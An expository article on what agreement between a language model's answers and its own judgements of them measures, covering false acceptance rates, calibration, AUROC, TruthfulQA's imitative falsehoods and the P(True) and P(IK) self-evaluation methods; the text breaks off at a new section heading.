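# What agreement between a language model's answers and its own judgements of them measures

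## Two ways of asking a model, and four readings of their agreement

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Most people use one to answer questions, but the same model can also take a question together with an answer and classify the answer as correct or incorrect. The model is the generator when it produces an answer (generating mode) and the judge when it marks one (judging mode). Researchers also call the judge a discriminator, validator, verifier or evaluator. In this section, the two modes agree when the judge accepts the generator's answer. Some experiments instead have both modes rank the same candidate answers and count matching rankings as agreement.

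Developers already rely on this agreement. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) describes coding agents that write a patch and then review it, and data pipelines in which a model generates labels and then discards those it marks as invalid. Often there is no answer key to check the result against. The agreement may show that the answer is true, or only that the model makes the same mistake twice.

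### One question, asked both ways

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple pair of prompts. The generating prompt is "Question: Who was the first president of the United States?" with "Answer:" on the next line, which the model continues. Suppose it continues with "George Washington".

The judging prompt starts with the same question, followed by "Proposed Answer: George Washington was the first president." The next lines are "Is the proposed answer:" and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The prompt ends with the unfinished line "The proposed answer is:", which the model completes with one of the two letters. The probability it puts on (A) is its rating of the answer.

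The two modes differ only in the prompt. Both use the same weights, the numbers fixed by training, and so were shaped by the same training text. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) describes this as one model with two distributions: the probability of an answer given a question, and the probability that an answer is valid given the question and the answer. The model receives no reference material before it judges. Kadavath and colleagues point out that it also has no explicit way to tell whether the proposed answer is its own.

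The two modes do not always agree. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the two ways of asking conceptually equivalent but lists reasons why their results can differ. The generator's probability may be spread over several contradictory answers, and the judge may be badly calibrated or may react to small changes in wording. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from September 2023, when ChatGPT answered 7+8 with 15 and then marked "7+8=15" as false. Because the two modes can disagree, their agreement carries some information, which can be interpreted in several ways.

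### Truth, self-knowledge, calibration or shared error

All four readings predict that the judge will usually accept the generator's answer when it is right, but they differ in their predictions for wrong answers.

Agreement may be a sign that an answer is true, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Solving an equation can take many steps, for example, while substituting a proposed solution back into it takes one. When checking is easier, the judge should reject most of the generator's wrong answers. Whether it is easier depends on the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles such as Sudoku than with questions of fact, where judging an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. A model that has a composer's birth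 year wrong, for instance, can't find the error with a quick calculation.

Agreement may instead come from self-knowledge, which is information a model has about its own knowledge, such as an internal trace of whether it recalled an answer or guessed. If so, the judge's rating should fall when the generator has guessed wrong. But the rating might also fall simply because the question is hard in general, a worry that Kadavath and colleagues raise about their own results. The better test is whether a model predicts its own errors more accurately than another model predicts them.

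In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on three models of seven to nine billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activations or another model's. Over whole question sets, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions, so one model's activations could substitute for another's. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations improved predictions by roughly 5% for facts but not for mathematics. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result on a full question set for two much larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, which learned to predict each other's correctness about as well as their own. Models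 therefore seem to have a little self-knowledge of this kind, but an experiment has to be designed to detect it.

Calibration is a weaker property than either of these. A judge is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the answers are right across a group, even if it misjudges individual answers. Suppose a well-calibrated judge gives 0.8 to each of fifty answers and accepts everything above 0.5. About ten of the fifty will be wrong, and the judge will accept all of those. Accepted wrong answers are evidence against calibration only if they occur more often than the stated probabilities imply.

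A further reading is shared error, in which whatever led the generator to a wrong answer also leads the judge to accept it. This can happen with an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is likely under the training text because people often write it. If agreement reflects shared error, we would expect the judge to accept wrong answers nearly as readily as right ones, and to accept its own errors more readily than other models' errors.

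In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same leniency in medical questions about images. Six open models answered questions from five datasets, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. To test whether the judges were equally lenient with other models, the researchers had every model judge the wrong answers of all six, with the source hidden. Even after they adjusted for each judge's overall leniency and the plausibility of each generator's errors, the odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. Hiding the answer and having the model solve the question again did not help much. In 79.0% of the cases known to be wrong, the new answer matched the old error or was compatible with it.

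Those were small models looking at scans. A related pattern appears when stronger models answer text questions repeatedly, without judging their answers. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 many versions of finance questions, which were reworded, reordered or translated. Consistent answers were much more likely to be right. Yet 60% of wrong answers had a consistency of 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

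More than one of these readings can hold for the same model. A judge can catch most arithmetic slips, give ratings that are well calibrated on average, and still accept every popular myth that the generator repeats.

### What an agreement rate hides

A little arithmetic shows why wrong answers matter so much. Let g be the probability that the generator is right. Let a be the rate at which the judge accepts right answers, and b the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. An accepted answer is either right and accepted, which happens with probability ga, or wrong and accepted, which happens with probability (1 − g)b. There is no third way to be accepted, so

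agreement = ga + (1 − g)b

and the chance that an accepted answer is right is the first part divided by the whole:

ga / (ga + (1 − g)b).

The formula needs no assumption that the two modes are independent. Any connection between them, shared error included, is already in a and b.

If g = 0.70 and a = 0.90, the generator answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge accepts 63 of those 70 answers. How many of the 30 wrong answers it accepts depends on b.

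| b | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement | Accepted answers that are right | Rejected answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6 of 30 | 69% | 91% | 77% |
| 0.80 | 24 of 30 | 87% | 72% | 46% |
| 0.90 | 27 of 30 | 90% | 70% | 30% |

Going down the table, the two modes agree more often, but their agreement becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right. With b = 0.20, acceptance raises the chance that an answer is right from 70% to 91%. With b = 0.80, the modes agree far more often, but acceptance raises that chance by only two points. With b = 0.90, the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so its verdict carries no information, and accepted answers are right 70% of the time, the same as for all answers. In general, acceptance raises the chance that an answer is right only if a is larger than b.

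The same agreement rate can also come with different accuracies. Suppose a much weaker generator is right on 30% of questions, and its judge has a = 0.90 and b = 0.60. Agreement is 0.27 + 0.42, or 69%, the same as in the first row of the table, but only 39% of the accepted answers are right. An agreement rate alone doesn't determine accuracy, however high it is and however many questions it is based on.

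In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) rearrange the same formula to calculate accuracy from the agreement rate: accuracy = (agreement rate − b) / (a − b). In the first row, that is (0.69 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.70. This requires measuring a and b on answers that people have already marked, and it fails when a and b are equal, because the division is by zero.

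The false acceptance rate b, which many papers call the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the judge calls correct. If any of the experiments that follow does not report b, its agreement figures support much less than they seem to.

Choi and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge other models' answers on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images. It accepted 84.4% of the right answers and 40.2% of the wrong ones (b). If the generator is right 70% of the time, the formula gives an accuracy of about 83% for accepted answers, which is a real gain despite the high b. However, the result from Jin and colleagues gives reason to expect a higher b when a model judges its own answers.

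Lu and colleagues measure the benefit as verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the generator's accuracy. The three rows of the table have gains of about 21 points, 2 points and zero. Verifier gain approximates the change in accuracy when a model keeps producing answers until the judge accepts one. When the models judged their own answers, the gains were small. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more, and they were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

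Reporting the judge's accuracy, the share of all answers that it marks correctly, does not solve this problem. If the generator is usually right, a judge that accepts nearly everything will also have high accuracy. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a text-only exam benchmark, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been about 81% accurate. When Choi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 mark those answers, it was 84% accurate. They calculated that estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy through this judge would take about four times as many human labels as having people mark a random sample directly.

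### Scores instead of verdicts

The judgements so far have been only yes or no. Often a judgement is a probability instead, which raises two separate questions.

One is calibration, which compares a judge's ratings with how often the answers are right. If a judge rates a set of answers at about 0.8, it is well calibrated on them when eight in ten are right and overconfident when only five in ten are. Researchers usually sort the ratings into ten bins, take the gap between the average rating and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps to get the expected calibration error. When Choi and colleagues asked eight current models to state a confidence along with each MMMU-Pro answer, all eight were overconfident on average. The best, Claude Sonnet 5, stated a confidence about 10 points above its accuracy, and the worst gap was almost 60 points.

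The ratings can also be judged by whether they separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Say two right answers are rated 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers are rated 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer is rated higher in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

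A judge can be well calibrated but have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If it rates every answer 0.70 and 70% are right, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5, because the ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it rates every right answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95, its AUROC is 1, even though it rates wrong answers 95% likely to be right. In the second case, a cutoff of 0.5 accepts every answer, so the false acceptance rate b is 1, while a cutoff of 0.97 makes it 0. The false acceptance rate therefore depends on the experimenter's choice of cutoff as well as on the model.

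### The judge that always says yes

If a judge accepts every answer, a and b are both 1, and agreement is g + (1 − g), which is 100% for any generator. Li and colleagues noticed this problem with the obvious measure of consistency and fixed it by randomizing the test. In one version, they prompt the generator at random for either a correct or an incorrect answer, and the judge has to label correct answers "True" and incorrect ones "False". In another, the judge sees two options in random order and has to pick the one the generator gave as correct. A judge that always gives the same reply then scores about 50%.

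Chance correction rescales agreement so that zero means the level expected from guessing. Mancoridis and Hitzig subtract this chance level from the observed agreement and divide by one minus the chance level. On a yes-or-no test, chance is 1/2, so 80% agreement becomes (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.60. If the judge has to pick one of four options, chance is 1/4 and the same 80% becomes 0.73. A score below zero means less agreement than guessing would produce.

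Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, has the same form but takes the chance level from how often each side gives each verdict. It can compare a judge with the answer key. In the last row of the table, the judge accepts 90% of answers and 70% of answers are right, so the two would match by chance 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 66% of the time. That is how often they do match, so kappa is zero. Kappa is 0.69 in the row with b = 0.20 and only 0.12 in the row with b = 0.80. The correction can be large in real data. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 models with human raters on MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two replies, and found that "85% agreement" there corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. It also found two models that gave almost the same verdicts on every rerun while clearly favouring replies in one of the two positions.

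Chance correction accounts for the lazy judge, but it doesn't detect shared errors when a model's two modes are compared only with each other and not with an answer key. In an example from Jacob and colleagues, the generator answers Nairobi when asked for Barack Obama's correct birthplace and Honolulu when asked for an incorrect one, and the judge accepts Nairobi and rejects Honolulu. This generator and judge pass the randomised test every time, with a perfect chance-corrected agreement of 1 and a false acceptance rate of 1.

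## TruthfulQA: questions on which many people are wrong

The wrong answer "Nairobi" reflects the popular claim that Barack Obama comes from Kenya, which a model that learns from what people write will see often. Its generating mode and its judging mode could easily pick up the same wrong answer. TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2021, consists of questions that invite this kind of mistake, so it is a natural place to check whether the two modes share popular misconceptions.

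### The argument from shared text

The reasoning behind the worry goes like this:

1. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text that people wrote.
2. On some questions, people write a false answer more often than the true one.
3. So a model that predicts this text well will tend to generate the false answer.
4. The judge is the same model, and its verdicts also follow what people most often write.
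5. So the judge will tend to accept the false answer.

If every step holds, agreement on these questions is no evidence that an answer is true. The problem should also get worse as models grow, because larger models predict their training text better.

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call false answers that arise this way imitative falsehoods, and contrast them with errors caused by poor learning. Their example of poor learning is that GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered "What is 1241 × 123?" with 14812. The right answer is 152,643. GPT-3 made this error because it hadn't learned to multiply reliably, not because people write 14812 after that question. Better learning should remove such errors, and there is no particular reason for a judge to favour 14812 over other numbers. A judge that can't multiply may still accept it, but would accept many other wrong numbers too.

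An imitative falsehood is a specific wrong answer that the training text makes likely. If the judge's verdicts also reflect that text, they will favour the same answer. We would therefore expect the false acceptance rate to stay high on popular misconceptions even as it falls on arithmetic.

### Building a test that GPT-3 would fail

Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, such as "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" They tried these on the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and threw out the ones it consistently got right. That left 437 questions. Having learned what tripped the model up, they wrote another 380 without testing them, for a total of 817 in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Each question comes with true and false reference answers and a source. (On knuckles, GPT-3 warned of arthritis. The reference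 answer is that nothing in particular happens.)

TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes. A separate rating records whether the answer is informative. The best model in 2021, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. The human baseline comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. Of that person's answers, 94% were truthful and 87% were both truthful and informative.

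The result that drew attention was inverse scaling, meaning that larger models did worse. With the ordinary prompt, the four sizes of GPT-3 scored as follows:

| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The last column shows that useful true answers did not become rarer as models grew. The answers that disappeared were true because they contained almost no information. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered "You smash a mirror", and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The larger models had become able to give a real answer, which was often the myth, but they had not lost truths that the smaller ones could state. This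 still fits the argument from shared text, but it is less alarming than if larger models knew less truth.

The researchers had selected the questions by testing them on GPT-3, so the low scores might reflect odd wording rather than misconceptions. When they changed one to three words in each question to make plain trivia of the same form, larger models did better than smaller ones. Rewording the original questions changed the scores little. GPT-Neo/J, a similar family of open models that had played no part in the selection, also became less truthful with size, falling from 43.6% truthful at 125 million parameters to 26.8% at 6 billion. Lin and colleagues concede that subtler weaknesses, related to meaning rather than form, are harder to rule out, but the evidence that the generator repeats popular falsehoods is good.

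### A multiple-choice test without a judge

The evidence that the judge shares the generator's misconceptions is much weaker. In 2021, no model did significantly better than random guessing on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice task, and larger models again did worse. These results suggest, but don't establish, that the models could not recognise a true answer even when shown one.

In the multiple-choice task, Lin and colleagues gave the model the question without a list of options, computed how likely it was to continue with each reference answer, and took the true answers' share of the total. If the true answer had a likelihood of 0.002 and two false ones had 0.005 and 0.003, the score would be 0.2. This task, like the generation task, measures what the model tends to generate, but on sentences that someone else wrote, so it is unsurprising that the two gave matching results. The match helps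 to show, as Lin and colleagues argue, that inverse scaling was not an artefact of human marking, but it isn't evidence about how well the models judge answers.

Kadavath and colleagues gave the same questions, in a different format, to models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each model saw all the options, labelled (A), (B) and so on, and picked a letter. In this format, larger models did not do worse, and the probabilities that the large models assigned to the letters were well calibrated.

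The difference could come from the models rather than the format, since these were Anthropic models, not GPT-3. However, in an appendix on newer models, Lin and colleagues report that an earlier Anthropic model showed inverse scaling when scored by likelihood, unless it had extra training to encourage honest answers. The comparison isn't controlled, since the two sets of models differ, but it makes the format the more likely explanation.

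This weakens the inference from the generator's errors to the judge's. Training text contains popular myths but also their corrections. Several of TruthfulQA's sources are Wikipedia pages, including a list of common misconceptions. A question asked alone may elicit whatever people most often say next, while a question shown with both the myth and its correction may elicit what people say when they compare the two. If so, a generator and a judge trained on the same text can make the same errors but won't always, and whether they do depends heavily on the prompt.

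But it doesn't refute the argument. Picking the best of several options is easier than judging one answer alone, because the true answer is there for comparison. And even a well-calibrated judge can accept many myths.

### Answers that give themselves away

Another problem with showing the options is that a model can rule some out without knowing the answer. Lin and colleagues had written many of the reference answers as paraphrases of each other, to help with marking free answers. If two options both claim, in different words, that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, neither can be the only correct one, so a model can rule out both. Alex Turner's *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree using such tricks could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question. The same flaw casts doubt on the lettered-option result, since larger models may simply be better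 at taking tests.

Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, responded with a version that has one true and one false answer per question. They chose the false answer by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the true one in form and length. Models performed very similarly on the old and new versions, and nearly all scored higher on the new one. Evans and colleagues take this as a sign that models had not been exploiting the extra options, since doing so should have raised their scores on the old version. This inference is weaker than it looks, because guessing gets 50% with two options but no more than 20% with five or six, so scores should rise on the new version anyway.

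In the new version, too, the correct answer can often be picked without the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose between the two answers alone, and it was right 83% of the time on questions held back from training. Some of that accuracy may come from real knowledge, because a sentence like "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" is recognisably false on its own.

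Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, ruled out that possibility. Their classifier uses only six features of an answer's style, such as length, hedging and number of negations, and it still picks out true answers with 68.9% accuracy. Most of that accuracy comes from negation. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. This makes sense, as the right response to a myth is often "No". It also means that a judge that merely favoured denials would appear well informed.

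To test the effect of such a preference, the researchers collected 131 new misconception questions in which the false answer has the style of a true one. A classifier built from Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA got only 26.7% right, far below the 50% expected from guessing. They then removed the pairs whose style most gave away the answer, leaving 476 of 790. Training on this cleaned set raised the result to 45.0%. However, the cleaned set ranked 14 open models in nearly the same order as the full set did. The style cues distort what a score means, but they don't seem to explain most of the differences between models.

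### Models judging their own answers to these questions

None of these tests has a model judge an answer that it wrote itself. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, did this with Google's PaLM-2 Large and a later version of GPT-3. They sampled several answers to each TruthfulQA question and scored them in different ways. One score was the answer's likelihood in generating mode, with or without an adjustment for length. Another came from judging mode: the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. A separate model, trained on human ratings, marked the answers true or false. The AUROCs, each for the answers that the score in question ranked highest, were:

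| Model | Likelihood | Likelihood, adjusted for length | Judging mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2 Large | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

A value below 0.5 means that false answers tended to score higher than true ones, which is the effect imitative falsehoods should have on the generator. (For PaLM-2 the effect disappears after adjusting for length, so it may have been due more to short answers than to myths.) PaLM-2's judge did much better than its generator's likelihoods, contrary to the argument from shared text, but GPT-3's judge was no better than guessing. Yet about 68% of the answers GPT-3's judge preferred were true, against 59% for PaLM-2, so GPT-3 was not simply the weaker model on these questions. Evidently, two models tested on the same misconceptions can differ a great deal in how well their judges detect them.

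PaLM-2's 0.74 may overstate how well it judges its own answers. The six style features of Namjoo and colleagues reach an AUROC of 0.715 on the benchmark's reference answers without any factual knowledge. If PaLM-2's own true answers also tended to begin with "No", that pattern could account for part of its score.

The results of a newer test look worse for self-judgement. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), four open models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 1B and Phi-4) rated their own answers after seeing several alternatives they had also generated. The average AUROC was 0.69 on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia questions, and 0.55 on TruthfulQA. All four models did worse on TruthfulQA; for example, Llama 2 fell from 0.75 to 0.57 and Llama 3.2 from 0.59 to 0.50. The paper's explanation is that self-assessment is "precisely what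 TruthfulQA is designed to defeat".

Marking errors could also have lowered the figure, because misconception questions often have many acceptable answers and another language model did the marking. But such errors can't fully explain the low figure, since the paper's own measure reached 0.63 with the same marks. That measure combines the generator's word probabilities with how sharply they respond to small changes in the model's weights. So these models contained some information about which answers were wrong that their verdicts didn't reflect.

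These were small models, and strong ones are much better at judging their own answers to trivia questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model reached an AUROC of 0.92 and Anthropic's Sonnet 0.96 when rating their own answers to 99 TriviaQA questions. It would be most useful to know how well the same models judge their answers to questions that invite misconceptions. A false acceptance rate would be more useful for this than an AUROC.

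Asking a model to reconsider its answers does not replace a good judge. *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models* (2023) reports that prompts to self-correct on TruthfulQA turned right answers wrong at a rate of about 0.45 and wrong answers right at a rate of about 0.15.

### What human feedback changes

The argument from shared text is based on pretraining, but developers also train models on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The model's answers can then differ from what people most often write. For example, a rater who knows that the knuckle story is a myth can give it a low rating, however common it is.

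The effect appeared early in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human preferences. Lin and colleagues report that, among its largest versions, performance improved with size again. Gopher did too, a DeepMind model whose developers had filtered its pretraining text more heavily for quality, so human feedback was not the only way to reverse the trend. But the improvement was so slow that a straight-line extrapolation implied an InstructGPT with 10^20 parameters would score only 48% on the multiple-choice task.

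That forecast did not hold. By January 2025 the highest scorers were often the most capable models, and Evans and colleagues judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level on the two-choice version. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that even models with pretraining alone no longer showed inverse scaling, although they still scored well below chat models of similar general ability. Inverse scaling also reversed on other tasks. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a contest, described in *Inverse Scaling*, that found 11 tasks on which larger models did worse, but on seven of them the trend reversed in Google's largest PaLM models. They class TruthfulQA as a case of unwanted imitation, and they considered it hard to predict how this kind of failure would change at larger scale.

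It is hard to say exactly how well the models of 2026 do on TruthfulQA. The best score on one public leaderboard in May was 66.9%, from Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, slightly below the 68.9% of the classifier that uses only style. In September that classifier was still ahead of 16 of the 18 models listed. But the two figures measure different things, because the models are given the question and the classifier is not. The leaderboard also tells us little about frontier models, since the top model in May had only eight billion parameters. Near the top of the scale, errors in the answer key start to matter too. Two outside checkers disagreed with 6% to 7% of the original reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these disagreements were the checkers' own mistakes. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date.

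Researchers also disagree about what a high score means. *Safetywashing* (2024) raises the possibility that truthfulness benchmarks merely track general capability. Evans and colleagues reply that TruthfulQA depends both on knowledge and on a "truthful orientation", which developers instil after pretraining. If every developer succeeded in instilling it, the remaining differences between models would mostly reflect knowledge. They add that developers may target these questions or similar ones. Models would then improve most on the most famous myths, and a good score would overstate how well they handle obscure ones.

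Training on human feedback affects the judge's ratings as well as the answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way looked badly calibrated, probably because the training concentrates probability on whatever received the most reward. They largely fixed this on three evaluations by dividing the model's log-probabilities by 2.5 and rescaling. On a true-or-false verdict, that turns a rating of 0.99 into about 0.86 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The adjustment doesn't reorder the ratings or move any of them across 0.5, so the judge still accepts any myth it accepted before, but with less confidence.

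Human feedback removes misconceptions that raters recognise, but it may strengthen the ones they hold. A rater who believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis will reward that answer. Because the same weights produce the model's answers and its judgements of them, the reward can change both.

### Misconceptions that nobody has noticed

To write a TruthfulQA question, someone must know that the popular answer is false and be able to cite a source. Every misconception in the benchmark has therefore already been corrected in writing, often on a page that models train on. A judge has the best chance of catching the generator on misconceptions like these. If everyone believed a falsehood, the answer key would list it as true, and a model that repeated it both as generator and as judge would get full marks. The out-of-date reference answers are a small example of this.

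Contradictions can reveal some errors without an answer key. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave 15 open models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so this test can't distinguish it from a model that is right. Gorbett and colleagues studied errors that two models share, but the same reasoning applies to errors shared by two modes of one model. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' verdicts, depending on the setting. The remaining errors were consistent and couldn't be detected without an answer key.

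An entrenched misconception is likely to produce consistent errors. A model that has thoroughly learned that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis will also label as false the claim that knuckle cracking is harmless. Gorbett and colleagues point out that the check finds the fewest errors in models that have learned to answer opposite claims consistently, because these models rarely contradict themselves, however often they are wrong.

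## P(True): a model rates its own answers

When we look for contradictions, we treat each verdict as a yes or no. A probability holds more information, because a judge that accepts both a fact and a myth may still rate the myth lower. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic built a self-evaluation method on P(True), their name for the probability a model gives, when asked, that a particular answer is correct. They also investigated whether these ratings draw on anything a model knows about itself. Four years later, it seems that they do, but only a little and only for some questions.

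### Sampling an answer and rating it

Kadavath and colleagues first have the model answer a question. They draw each word at random, with the probability the model assigns to it, so the model can answer the same question differently on different tries. They then put one answer into the true-or-false prompt described earlier and record its P(True).

In another version, the model first sees more of its own answers. For the question "Who was the third president of the United States?", the prompt lists five "brainstormed ideas" (James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington) and then asks whether Monroe is right. This improved the ratings considerably for short answers and less for long ones. It also makes the model's judgements depend more on the answers it generates. Seeing Jefferson twice is a useful hint, but if the model had generated the same myth five times, the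 repetition would be misleading evidence that the myth is true.

The models were the same ones that took the lettered version of TruthfulQA, with pretraining only. They answered trivia questions, arithmetic problems and school maths problems, filled in missing words in passages, and wrote short Python functions. AUROC rose with model size, even though each larger model was judging its own, more sophisticated answers. The ratings were well calibrated only when the researchers put twenty already judged answers into the prompt. These examples improved calibration more than AUROC, presumably because the model could already rank the answers and the examples showed it how often answers of that kind are right.

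Kadavath and colleagues then kept only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5. These were substantially more accurate than the full set of answers, and the difference grew with model size. They concluded that judging was improving faster than generating. The higher accuracy means that the model accepted a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones, but it doesn't show which errors got through. The researchers published charts of the ratings rather than a false acceptance rate.

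Models of every size were better at classifying answers from smaller models than their own. Kadavath and colleagues observed that models "tend to find their own samples more plausible". They suggest that a model's own errors may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers, or that the model is overconfident about them. Smaller models probably also make cruder mistakes, which would be easier to spot.

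Good results on multiple-choice questions also did not guarantee good judgement of a single answer. The large models were well calibrated with lettered options, but when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, so it was much worse at recognising that no option was good enough than at picking the best one.

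The method works somewhat differently on newer models, which have had further training to follow instructions. *Generalized Correctness Models* used P(True) to rate answers to MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. AUROC was 0.81 for answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.71 for answers from Gemma 3 27B, and the expected calibration errors were 0.22 and 0.20. The ratings still ranked answers fairly well but were about 20 percentage points off as probabilities. A model trained on the past successes and failures of eight models cut the calibration error to 0.03 or less and raised AUROC to 0.89 and 0.87.

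### A calibrated judge with a blind spot

Good calibration can coexist with complete failure on one kind of error. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and its judge uses only two ratings:

| Rating | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 10, all popular myths |
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 80, all slips in arithmetic |

Calibration is perfect, since 90% of the answers rated 0.9 are right and 20% of those rated 0.2 are. AUROC is fairly good at 0.85, counting ties as half. With a cutoff of 0.5, the judge accepts 10 of the 90 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 11%, but those 10 include all the myths.

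Suppose the same model gets 100 questions that invite myths, answers 60 of them with the myth, and rates all 100 answers at 0.9. Agreement between the two modes has doubled, from 50% to 100%, while the share of accepted answers that are right has fallen from 90% to 40%. The judge treats myths exactly as it did before, but the mix of questions has changed, and calibration only describes ratings over a particular mix. Agreement concerns individual verdicts, and a judge can have any level of agreement at any level of calibration.

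Similarly, in the 2022 experiments, the 52-billion-parameter model rated almost all of its arithmetic answers above 0.5 when the prompt contained only a fixed set of six examples. Right answers still tended to get higher ratings than wrong ones, but a cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected hardly any of either.

As Kadavath and colleagues describe P(True), "correct" in the prompt means accepted as true in the wider world, "i.e. according to humans". They concede that their analysis does not distinguish the truth from what humans say. This can matter a great deal for trivia questions, because a judge that gives a high rating to a misconception everyone shares is following the prompt. It hardly matters for a Python function, because running tests can settle whether it works.

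### P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(True) is a rating of a particular answer, so it is mostly about the world. Kadavath and colleagues also trained the model to make a prediction about itself. Before proposing any answer, it predicts the probability that it will answer a given question correctly, which they call P(IK), short for "I know".

The researchers had the model answer each training question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", which taught the model to predict a probability of about two thirds that it knew the answer. They added an extra output to the network for this prediction and trained the whole model along with it.

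They trained one version on trivia alone and another on four of the tasks. Neither saw the school maths problems in training. The AUROCs for the largest model were:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Missing words | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths | 0.62 | 0.75 |

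Some of the skill carried over to new tasks, but the ratings were poorly calibrated there. The version trained on trivia gave low ratings to almost all the missing-word questions, whether or not the model could answer them.

P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. The largest model put its chance of correctly answering which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013 at 18%. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. For maths problems, good hints raised the ratings most, but misleading hints also raised them somewhat.

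A model could produce every result so far without self-knowledge if it had learned only how hard questions are in general. Adding 4 and 9 is easier than multiplying 423 by 740 for nearly any model, and an article containing the answer makes a question easier for any reader.

### "I know this" or "this is easy"

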